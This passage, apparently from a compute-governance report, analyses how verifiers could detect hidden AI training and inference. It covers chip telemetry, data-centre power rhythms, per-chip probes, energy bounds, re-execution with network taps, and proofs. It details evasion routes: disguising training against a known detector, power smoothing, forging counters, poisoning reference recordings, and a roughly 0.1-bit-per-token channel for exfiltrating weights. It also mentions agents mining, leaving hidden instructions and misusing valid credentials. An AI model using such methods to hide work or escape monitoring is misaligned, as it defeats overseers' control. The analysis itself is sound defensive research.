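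Storing the telemetry would let the verifier check again for hidden runs it had missed. Nine four-byte readings a second come to about 1.1 gigabytes per chip per year, or only about 114 terabytes for a cluster of 100,000 chips. The classifier recognised every disguise once it had trained on examples, so inspectors who discovered a new disguise could search several years of old recordings for it. That would be too late to stop a hidden run, but a human operator would have to worry about being found out later, and a government could learn that a secretly trained model exists.

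Scher and Thiergart doubt that any verification method designed today would withstand a superintelligent AI system, and think trying to design one now is probably futile. For less extreme cases, they note that developers can use AI to improve verification as well as to defeat it, and that some methods are easier to update than others. A detector that reads telemetry is software, so an operator can replace it much faster than they could replace a generation of chips.

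### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

The description of training above fits pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a program or another model scores the model's attempts at tasks, known as rollouts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. The chips produce rollouts by running the model with the same software that a company uses to serve customers.

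*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute for this stage into three parts:

total compute = rollouts + updates to the weights + scoring

In reinforcement learning, only the updates to the model include a backward pass. The measured share taken up by rollouts, in which the model generates answers, varies with the length of those answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that rollouts took 84 per cent of the time for a programming model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95 per cent when the limit was 32,000 or higher. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that they took 70 per cent of computing resources at 16,000 tokens. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured 49 per cent of the time for a workload with shorter answers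 and 58 per cent for a version with longer reasoning.

A single round of rollouts for a model with 32 billion weights typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *SortedRL*. That is 30 to 40 consecutive 30-second windows with no backward pass, and even a perfect detector of backward passes would label them all as inference. If a developer runs rollouts and updates on separate machines, most of the chips may never perform a backward pass. The chips' overall level of activity doesn't help identify training either. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training, because generating outputs uses them less efficiently.

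This matters because developers rely on reinforcement learning for some of the abilities that regulators worry about most. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. Epoch AI thinks that expanding the training after pre-training probably let OpenAI build GPT-5 with less total training compute than GPT-4.5, while surpassing it on many useful tasks. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of growing inference depend crucially on whether developers use it to improve a model's answers to customers or as part of training inside the laboratory. Telemetry from a chip generating text would look much the same in both cases.

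Some remaining differences might help a future detector. *History Rhymes* describes how, during reinforcement learning, the slowest answers hold up the whole step, and chips that finish early often sit idle until the rest catch up. The developer then has to send new weights to every machine that generates rollouts. A service answering customers has no reason to pause and restart this way. A detector that compared many chips over several hours could look for the pattern, although developers are working hard to eliminate the idle time because it wastes money. The ordinary training in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment was conventional training and fine-tuning, so their detection rates should not be applied to reinforcement learning.

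An agent that wanted to improve a copy of itself could therefore do much of the work with computation classified as inference. It would still need some training updates, which a detector might catch if it monitored the right chips.

### How much the readings are worth in each position

Telemetry is most useful against an agent that rents its machines. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a tenant controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system or the hardware, so the cloud company can take readings at a level the agent cannot reach. That assumption fails where a company rents out whole machines and hands over control of the operating system. Customers may also lawfully train models, so a training label matters when it contradicts what the customer declared or when the job is large enough to need reporting.

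An insider with ordinary permissions may be equally unable to change the readings, but it can hide a training job more easily on its developer's cluster, where researchers start such jobs all day. To catch it, the developer would have to compare the detector's labels with a list of jobs that a person had approved. If an agent used an approved training job to train something else, the job would still match the list.

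For either agent, the most likely hidden workload is a running copy of a finished model. That is inference, so even a detector that never made a mistake would pass it. If the copy runs on chips that should be idle, the operator can find it without a random forest, because the reading for processor use will be well above zero. If it runs on chips that already serve customers, the readings will probably look normal.

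The case for telemetry fails when the agent controls the computer that contains the chip. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that software with full control of that computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that improving the classifier cannot then help, because it never receives the real measurements. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their results assume that hardware protects the telemetry from tampering. Without such protection, the 98.2 per cent figure offers no assurance against an agent that administers a cluster, an outsider with full control of a hacked machine, or a human operator helping to hide the work.

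Monfared and colleagues propose a test for a verifier that trusts neither the computer nor the chip. The verifier sends puzzles that the chip can solve in time only if enough of its processing power and memory is free. A late answer suggests that the chip was busy with something else. They treat the results as indications of use and do not claim that the puzzles would withstand every attack. The puzzles also consume power, take up time on the chip and cannot distinguish training from inference. They would be most useful on chips that an operator has declared idle, where any work would need explaining.

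## Measuring a data centre's power from outside

A verifier can clamp its own meter around the data centre's supply cable. An agent that can forge its chips' readings cannot forge the meter's readings, because no program on the monitored machines is connected to the meter. The agent can change how much power the machines draw, but the meter will record the change.

Such a meter works with any make of chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list power measurement among the checks for a monitored facility, along with inspectors, cameras and measurements of network traffic. They suggest power measurement might cover older chips without built-in security features. But it helps only in buildings the verifier knows about. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. No such meter would detect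 an outsider agent running copies on a few stolen machines at a time.

A verifier could use power readings to identify what kind of work the machines did, or to estimate how much they did. These tasks need different methods, and the results are much better for the kind of work than for the amount.

### The rhythm of training

When chips that train a model together pause to exchange results, their power draw falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, models this as a cycle that repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and the draw drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange. All the chips do this at the same time, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them.

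Electrical engineers already know this rhythm as a problem. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes the same dips and studies how they can set off oscillations in the grid. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) report on a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and warn that synchronised training can cause power swings across a whole site. The load from inference follows users' requests, so no single frequency stands out.

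The rhythm drifts, so a verifier can't simply look for a peak at one frequency. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. The researchers therefore borrowed a technique that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow faint tones that drift in frequency.

The detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. The contrast of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame. Plotted on a grid of time against frequency, a training run appears as a bright line that bends as the rhythm drifts. The detector finds the path across the grid with the highest score:

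score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) ÷ number of frames

A path loses points for moving because random bright spots appear in any data, and a path that could jump freely between them would score well on noise. There are 23^36 possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm builds the best one frame by frame without trying them all. In one example, an inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

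The researchers set the threshold so that 1 per cent of five-minute windows would cause a false alarm when the main workload was inference. The detector then caught every training run whose rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 per cent of runs at the largest drift they tried, 1.5 hertz. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of runs that did not drift but only 23 per cent of those that drifted by 0.4 hertz.

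The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection falls to 33 per cent. A meter that filters out rapid changes before taking its readings would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies.

An operator's existing sensors may not be good enough for a verifier. Ardestani and colleagues describe a Meta system that polls critical power equipment at most once every three seconds. It also sends the readings through the company's own network, where an agent with administrator rights might be able to alter them. The verifier would need a separate meter and a separate way to get the readings out.

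### Training that hides its rhythm

The researchers next assumed that the operator wants to hide the training run and knows the detector, its settings and its alarm threshold. This is realistic for an agent, which could read the published paper. They tried eight kinds of concealment at a total of 46 settings. The detector caught at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings.

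A frontier run lasts months, so a verifier can combine evidence from many windows. The researchers simulated 200 day-long runs under each of the two most effective forms of concealment, using a test that would falsely flag about one honest day in a thousand.

| Concealment | Five-minute windows hidden | Runs caught within an hour | Runs caught within a day | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
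| Most effective | 73% | 44% | 87% | 93% |
| Next most effective | 55% | 68% | 100% | 267% |

The extra compute is what the operator needs to match the quality of a model trained without concealment. Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations takes 32,000 H100s about 90 days. The most effective concealment method would extend that to about 174 days, and the other method to about 330.

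Watching for longer would not necessarily catch the remaining 13 per cent of runs. For 25 of the 26 that escaped detection, the evidence did not build up over time, so the same test could have continued indefinitely without raising an alarm. The estimates of how much concealment impairs training are less certain than the detection rates, because they come from training a language model with only 30 million parameters. When the researchers tuned the training settings to suit the concealment, the estimate of 93 per cent fell to 81. An agent with time to experiment might reduce it further, or find a form of concealment that the researchers did not try.

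### Simulated power and missing rhythms

The study used only simulated power traces. The training part follows a model that grid researchers built from published measurements. They reported that it broadly resembles public power traces, but they could not test it more closely because data-centre companies keep their own measurements secret. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real service. Since the alarm threshold depends on what inference power traces look like, the false-alarm rate in a working data centre could be quite different. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the study on real machines.

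The method is also designed to find a run that uses most of a data centre's computing power. In the standard simulation, the main workload accounted for 90 per cent of the peak power used for AI computing. The detector still caught every run when that share fell to 20 per cent, equivalent to 20,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. But the simulated honest data centre also contained four small training runs, each accounting for 1.25 per cent of the power, and the researchers set the alarm threshold with those runs included. An agent that diverted 1,000 of 100,000 chips to fine-tune a model would look much like one of these small runs.

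The method cannot detect work that has no shared rhythm. Copies of a finished model can each run at their own pace, so they leave no line for the detector to follow, however many chips they occupy. The same is probably true of the rollouts that take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. The researchers also exclude training in which the chips do not wait for each other, so advances that let chips communicate less during training could weaken the signal.

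Honest operators may remove the pulses in training's power draw before any agent tries to. Meta developed a way to smooth its power draw to protect the grid and its own equipment. On a region-scale training cluster, this removed the pulses completely, and Ardestani and colleagues put the loss of performance below 3 per cent. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply that would make a rack of training chips look like a slowly changing load from the grid's side. It reports that some new data-centre projects were not approved because of the instability that training can cause. If smoothing becomes a condition of connecting to the grid, a flat power trace will be normal and the verifier will have no reason to suspect it.

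This is a serious problem for the claim that hiding carries a large penalty, since 3 per cent is far less than 93. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* does not model a completely flat load. It suggests placing another meter between the chips and any energy store that smooths their draw, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. An agent would need human help to install such a store, though it could benefit from one the operator had already bought. The extra meter would not help where the chips' own draw is already level.

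### Probes on individual chips

A verifier who measures each chip separately doesn't need the power draw of thousands of chips to rise and fall together. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of a single H200 and took about ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computation with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Cutting the number of readings 256-fold lowered the accuracy only to about 95 per cent.

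They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, and tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip during the weight update raised the fourth figure to at least 98 per cent. These rates are better than those Rahman and Tajdari obtained from on-chip telemetry against a similar disguise, and the operator's software cannot forge the power measurements.

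But each probe covers only one chip, and somebody has to protect it against tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably need a continuous presence on the site. Fitting probes to all 100,000 chips in a large cluster would take a lot of work. A verifier could fit them to a random sample instead, but an agent running a small job would then have a good chance of using only chips without probes.

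Kimpson's study caught all 188 hidden training episodes by looking for departures from the declared work. The verifier records the chip's current while the chip runs the work the operator has declared, and the monitor later flags any reading that looks different, so nobody has to anticipate how an evader might disguise training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds.

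An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. This makes the monitor less precise for enforcing a rule about training, but possibly better for finding an agent. When Kimpson left the reading of users' prompts out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all of it, even though it is ordinary inference. The monitor might therefore flag a hidden model doing a kind of work that the operator had not declared, but it probably wouldn't flag a copy of the declared model doing the same kind of work as the public service.

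The reference recordings are a weak point if an agent already administers the machines when the recordings are made. Training that ran during the recordings could cause the monitor to classify later training as normal, and no alarm would reveal the problem. In one test, when training made up 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, detection of the hardest case fell to zero. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training runs. These tests must resemble the hardest cases, because the faulty monitor still detected more than 99 per cent of undisguised training.

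The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters. A commercial service runs many models under changing loads, and the verifier would need recordings of all of them. In a small trial, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of honest work when it relied on recordings from a different day.

### How much computation the power allows

Many data centres may lawfully train small models, so finding a training rhythm there doesn't prove a violation. The verifier also needs to know how much computing took place. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used limits how much computing could have been done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight that limit is.

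They start from a simple relation:

P = r × F + P₀

Here P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation in joules. P₀ is the overhead, the power used for everything except computation, such as cooling and keeping idle chips switched on.

The value of r depends on the number format, the data, where the chip stores the data and the chip's voltage. In measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, changing the number format alone changed r by a factor of 13.5. The meter measures only P, so it can't distinguish many low-energy operations from a few high-energy ones that draw the same power.

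Over a period of T seconds, the machine uses a total energy of

E = r_d × C_d + r_c × C_c + E₀

where C_d is the number of declared operations, C_c the number of hidden (covert) ones, r_d and r_c the average energy that each kind takes, and E₀ the overhead energy. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really ran, which the verifier would have to check by other means.

Even then, the verifier knows only that r_d lies somewhere between r_min and r_max, and that the overhead energy can vary by an amount ΔE₀. An honest operator might have the highest costs, so the verifier has to accept any total up to that level. If the true costs are the lowest possible, the difference is available for hidden work:

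C_c ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × C_d + ΔE₀] ÷ r_c,min

where r_c,min is the least energy that a hidden operation can take. To express the result as a share of the machine's capacity, divide both sides by C_max, the number of operations it could perform in T seconds at full speed in the declared number format. Writing h for C_d ÷ C_max, the share that the declared work uses, gives

hidden share ≤ h × (r_max − r_min) ÷ r_c,min + ΔE₀ ÷ (r_c,min × C_max)

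The hidden work also needs machine time. Declared work occupies at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves 1 − h for everything else. If the chip runs the hidden work's number format γ times as fast as the declared one, then

hidden share ≤ γ × (1 − h)

Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the effective limit. More declared work makes unexplained energy easier to hide but leaves less free time. The verifier's worst case is the value of h at which the two limits are equal.

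For 16-bit declared work on an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Hidden 8-bit work took as little as 0.51 picojoules and could run twice as fast, and the overhead varied by about 41 watts. With these values, the limits are equal when

2.14h + 0.26 = 2 × (1 − h)

which gives h ≈ 0.42 and a hidden share of 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because C_max counts operations at the slower speed of the declared format.

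That worst case combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and perhaps no real schedule can achieve all three together. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tried to hide work on an actual chip. They compared pairs of runs that performed the same declared work and used almost the same energy, but one run in each pair also did extra computation. The largest hidden load that passed the verifier's test was 0.41 of capacity, so a power meter combined with a check of the declared number format can miss at least that much hidden work.

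### A cluster of 100,000 chips

To see what these shares mean, take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Its full capacity is

100,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^24 operations a day

and the time needed to hide 10^26 operations is 10^26 divided by the daily capacity and the hidden share. Each check in the last three rows comes on top of those before it.

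| What the verifier has | Hidden share of capacity | Days to hide 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter and checked number format, worst case | 1.16 | 10 |
| The same, largest load hidden in the experiment | 0.41 | 28 |
| Re-execution of declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 34 |
| Assurance that hidden work uses as much energy per operation as parts of a real language model | 0.071 | 163 |
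| Assurance that the chips stay warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 | 196 |

With the strongest set of checks, the verifier has about half a year to notice a hidden run of threshold size, but this depends on conditions nobody can yet guarantee. Re-execution helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which outsiders currently have no way to confirm. Without the clock speed, the hidden share stays near 1. The drop in the hidden share from 0.34 to 0.071 is based on two layouts of a single language-model component, and other useful work might take less energy. Much of the uncertainty remaining at a hidden share of 0.059 comes from the overhead, and a trusted direct reading of the overhead would roughly halve the share, to 0.030.

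These times are extrapolated from measurements on individual A100s to a hypothetical cluster of faster chips. Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, not from a meter on the power cable, and they give no version of the bound for a whole building. The clock speed hardly changed during their main measurements of energy per operation. An operator who could vary it would have a wider range of energy use per operation to exploit, so even 1.16 may be too low.

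The figures may also overstate how soon a hidden frontier model could be ready. The 0.41 result came from hidden 8-bit arithmetic, which the researchers don't consider a workable way to pre-train such a model. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit arithmetic, the worst case would drop from 1.16 to 0.66.

Even at its tightest, the bound offers little protection against smaller workloads. A share of 0.059 equals 5,900 chips in this cluster, and an agent could complete a fine-tuning job of 10^24 operations within that margin in about two days. A copy of Kimi K3 on sixteen chips would use 0.016 per cent of the cluster and draw about 20 kilowatts in a building that uses 125 megawatts. No plausible improvement in power measurement at the building's supply would reveal that copy.

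### Who pays for the concealment

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* concludes that hiding training from a power meter is expensive. Erben and colleagues' estimates imply a price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations. At that price, 93 per cent more compute would add roughly $65 million, enough to matter to a company.

An agent that runs on its developer's cluster, or on machines it has broken into, does not pay for the chips, so the owner unknowingly bears the cost of concealment. That cost could deter an agent that rents machines with limited funds, or a human operator helping one, but compute governance already has some influence over both through payments and penalties.

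An agent that doesn't pay for its compute still loses time when it disguises training this way, as it does with other disguises. The 29-day fine-tuning job on a thousand H100s would take 56 days if the disguise required 93 per cent more compute, and 106 days if it required 267 per cent more. The risk of discovery during that time depends on whether anyone keeps track of idle and failed chips.

If hiding a training run doubles the compute it needs, an agent may instead use the same chips to run copies of a finished model, which need no disguise because their power draw lacks the rhythm of training. A verifier who makes hidden training take more compute could therefore end up with more hidden inference, and would then have to check whether the inference in a data centre is what its operator declared.

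## Checking that the declared work is what ran

The most direct way to test an operator's account of what its machines did is to rerun some of the work. If the operator declares that a particular model answered a request, the verifier can give that model the same request and compare the answers. This tests the computation itself, while power meters and telemetry record only its side effects.

The EU's AI Act already requires companies to declare compute. They must document how much they used to train a general-purpose model, and notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations or is about to. Erben and colleagues expect two kinds of cheating, which are understating the size of a run and not declaring it at all.

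To catch understated compute, Erben and colleagues suggest estimating it twice, once from the number of chips and their running time, and once from the size of the model and its training data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. The method needs few resources, but they concede that it cannot detect fraud, because the company supplies the figures for both estimates. A company whose agent had secretly trained an extra model would pass, since both estimates would describe only the run that the staff knew about.

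For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers, who cannot help if an agent has deceived them too.

### Re-execution step by step

Shavit's 2023 scheme used re-execution to check training runs. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that could also check inference, for rival states that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. It works as follows:

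1. A network tap, a device that copies everything passing through a cable, records the data entering and leaving a group of servers.
2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data, a short fingerprint like the ones in Shavit's scheme. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The operator writes a manifest, which states which job each stretch of data belongs to.
4. At some later date, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
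5. Computers in a sealed environment inside the operator's own building check the data against the hashes and run the declared job again.
6. The computers compare the new output with the recorded one. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a set of computers, and no verdict leaves the building unless all three sets agree.

The chips that repeat the calculation receive the inputs but not the recorded output, so a compromised chip cannot copy the expected answer. An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, either the declaration was false or there was a technical fault, and somebody has to investigate.

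Scher and Thiergart considered rerunning work in a data centre that both sides trust. They warned that the code for a job contains the model's weights and design, so keeping it secret there might require new hardware or very strict security. Cankaya's proposal avoids moving the data by placing the checking equipment on the operator's premises. It is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system.

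Committing to the data immediately helps against an agent that takes over a cluster's administration. The taps in this design have fixed functions and run no software that an agent could alter. An agent that gained administrator rights on Wednesday could delete or change Tuesday's records, but the verifier would already hold Tuesday's hashes. The agent could also write a false manifest, but it would fail the check if the verifier happened to draw a false entry.

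### How many records to check

The sampling formula given for Shavit's scheme also applies here. If a share f of the records is false, n checks have a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of finding at least one false record. A 95 per cent chance requires roughly 3/f checks.

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.016% | 18,700 |

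The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a service that answers billions of requests needs no more checks than a small one. The last row is the case of a copy of Kimi K3 running on sixteen chips in a cluster of 100,000, assuming the agent declares its work as something else and produces records in proportion to its chips. Even 18,700 reruns would be a small expense for a company with that many chips.

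The formula assumes that a false record always fails the check. If the check detects only a fraction d of false records, f × d replaces f. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing companies that sell access to language models, gives an example in which a company cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the check detects 1 per cent of the cheating. The auditor would need only about 3,000 checks.

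Cankaya relies on these odds for deterrence, because a state that wants to cheat secretly fails if it is caught even once. An agent may have less to lose from discovery, as the first section explained, but sampling can still find it. Timing is a bigger difficulty, since a verifier who checks last month's records will find the agent only after it has been active.

### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

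Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). An AI chip may add the same numbers in a different order depending on its software and on how many requests it is processing together (the batch size). These tiny differences can change a word in an answer, which can alter the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

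Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by setting a tolerance. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, they should get nearly the same tokens. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. For the rest, the verifier scores how far the operator's token was from the one selected by the verifier's own copy of the model, and averages the scores over many tokens. The operator fails the check if the average is above the range seen on machines that ran the declared work.

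After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from one with its weights compressed to 4 bits. It had more trouble detecting a small change in one model's randomness setting when the honest machines included two kinds of chip, which required a wider tolerance. Rerunning also takes less computing time than the original work because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once, often at three to five times the original speed.

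Karvonen and colleagues also tested a quicker check that compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect the same compression. They warn that these fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it.

Any tolerance leaves some room for hidden messages in a model's output. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate the room at about 0.1 bits per token, using results from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The theoretical maximum without verification is about 17 bits. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the remaining capacity is

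0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an agent could send a terabyte of model weights out of the building in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the agent controls every output of a fully occupied cluster. An agent that controlled 1 per cent of the outputs would need most of a year.

Verifiers may be able to eliminate the tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated inference gave identical results down to the last bit when the runs used the same chip model, software, number format for the weights, division of the model among chips and batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to record one extra number each time the model runs. Some routines for compressed models were exceptions because they add numbers in whatever order they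 arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the exact arithmetic of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier would not need to own every type of chip.

Exact reruns would make it harder for an agent to hide its own requests among those of customers. The extra requests would increase the batch size, so if the operator's log left them out, the rerun would usually produce slightly different results. The check could still miss some hidden requests, because some changes in batch size had no effect on the results.

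Exact matching is hard for a company with many kinds of chips and custom software. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary at such companies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* adds that the verifier must reproduce any shortcuts the operator uses to generate text faster. All these experiments concerned inference, so their match rates may not hold for training.

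### Work that nobody recorded

A verifier can sample only records that exist. If an agent starts a job on idle chips and no system records it, f is zero and the formula gives no chance of detection, however many records the verifier checks. A declaration therefore has to include every job as well as describe each one accurately.

Network taps address this by recording everything that crosses a boundary, whether or not anyone declares it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues would place them on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. If the verifier asked about any outgoing data, the operator would have to explain which declared job produced it. Glass splitters in the optical cables would send a copy of the hashes to both sides, so each could check that they are correct without trusting the other's electronics.

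The researchers say such taps do not directly prevent hidden work but make it hard to get the results out. A tap would have recorded the mining traffic of Alibaba's ROME agent, but an agent that wanted to sabotage its developer's research could do so without sending anything out of the building. The design also does not limit hidden messages coming in.

Taps could surround smaller groups of machines. Cankaya's system would treat a few hundred chips as a unit and record what passes between units, which would expose more of an agent's communication. But a copy of Kimi K3 needs only sixteen chips, so it would easily fit inside one unit. Monitoring the connections between individual chips would reveal more but would require handling far more data. Training is harder to fit inside one unit because a single run may occupy the whole cluster.

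The hardware for these taps is at an early stage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues tested part of their design in a simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits a second. They cite existing equipment that works at full speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The scheme also requires someone to guard the building against every other way of sending data out.

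Another way to check for a hidden model is to fill a machine's memory with incompressible random data, then ask the machine to return randomly chosen pieces by a deadline. A machine that still holds a model will not have room for all the data. The copy of Kimi K3 described earlier occupies about 1.6 terabytes across its chips, which would be hard to overlook. Filling the memory also erases whatever was there before, including any agent the operator did not know about.

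Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole unit would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours. The machines can do nothing else in the meantime, so an operator could do this only occasionally. The verifier must also check that a machine isn't fetching the data from another one nearby. Reading memory in the same server takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while reading it from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can measure that difference over a network.

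The verifier could also check whether the declared jobs account for the chips' time. By rerunning jobs, it can measure how much work each one involves and compare the total with what the chips could have done. If the declared jobs account for 90 per cent of a chip's busy time, the operator should be able to explain the rest. Reruns also allow a tighter limit on hidden computation to be calculated from power meter readings. But operators never use their chips at exactly full efficiency, and the shortfall can easily conceal the work of sixteen chips in 100,000.

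Kimpson's monitor, which compares a chip's electric current with recordings of its declared work, could be used to look for unrecorded jobs between reruns. But an innocent omission from the recordings can disable it. In one test, Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings that defined normal work for the monitor, but kept them in the recordings that set its alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. Running some known training exposed the fault, because the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of it.

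Even a complete record of one building can miss computation done elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue verifiable receipts for the data they process. It notes as an unsolved problem that somebody might bring in extra computation disguised as an input, such as training data. If an undeclared model produced the data, the receipts for the final training run would not include that model's work.

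Most designs of this kind are meant for large projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because small violations are hard to tell from statistical noise. It suggests that network taps and security features on the chips might also allow checks on small deployments of frontier models, but describes sensors and reports from staff as unlikely to be reliable at that scale.

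### Proofs instead of reruns

An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data involved. The verifier would not need a sealed room full of trusted computers, because checking the proof requires only mathematics. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation.

Estimates of proving time differ enormously. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparation. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation of 18 days of proving for an answer of 2,000 tokens, plus 23 days of preparation, and call the method impractical. That extrapolation counts both times in full for every token, but Cankaya points out that the 803-second proof covered a pass over 2,048 tokens. Since the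 verifier is checking a finished answer, one pass over the whole text should be enough, as it is in Karvonen and colleagues' reruns.

On that reading, 3,000 proofs would keep 28 A100s busy for a day, or 62 if the operator had to repeat the preparation each time. In the zkLLM experiments, the compute needed for each proof rose roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that held for a model a hundred times larger, the same audit would take ten times as many chips, still a small share of a large company's fleet, but that is too far beyond the measurements to rely on the trend. Newer systems such as *Jolt Atlas* (2026) are designed to reduce the compute needed by checking many operations against tables of correct values.

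Proofs have weaknesses besides their cost:

- zkLLM and similar systems work with whole numbers, so their results can differ slightly from those of the original chips.
- Many systems also require the operator to publish the model's design, though not its weights.
- Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass proofs of inference cheaply.
- Proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation.
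- Proofs that a chip has done useful work establish only a minimum amount of declared computation.

None of these proofs can rule out a job that nobody declared, so the operator would still need taps or some other complete record.

### A true record of unauthorised work

Suppose a company declares that copies of its model spent the night repairing software. They did, but one copy also wrote instructions for later agents and left them where those agents would look, as agents did in OpenAI's and AISI's tests. The taps record the instructions, the hashes match, and the rerun produces the same instructions word for word, so the verifier correctly confirms the declaration. Re-execution can establish which model ran, what it received and what it produced, but even an exact rerun cannot establish whose purpose the output served.

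Cankaya separates whether a computation was correct from whether it complied with the rules, and regards the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. But in that design, the cheater is a government or company that knows what it is hiding. An operator deceived by its own agent would sign the manifest in good faith. Reruns would not have exposed the break-in at Hugging Face either.

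One improvement would be to record who requested each piece of work and compare the requests with a list of jobs that people have approved. This would help expose an agent that sends extra requests to a model already serving others, because those requests would not match any approved job. An agent with a broad assignment could still attach its own work to it, and the agents in the 2026 incidents often held valid credentials.

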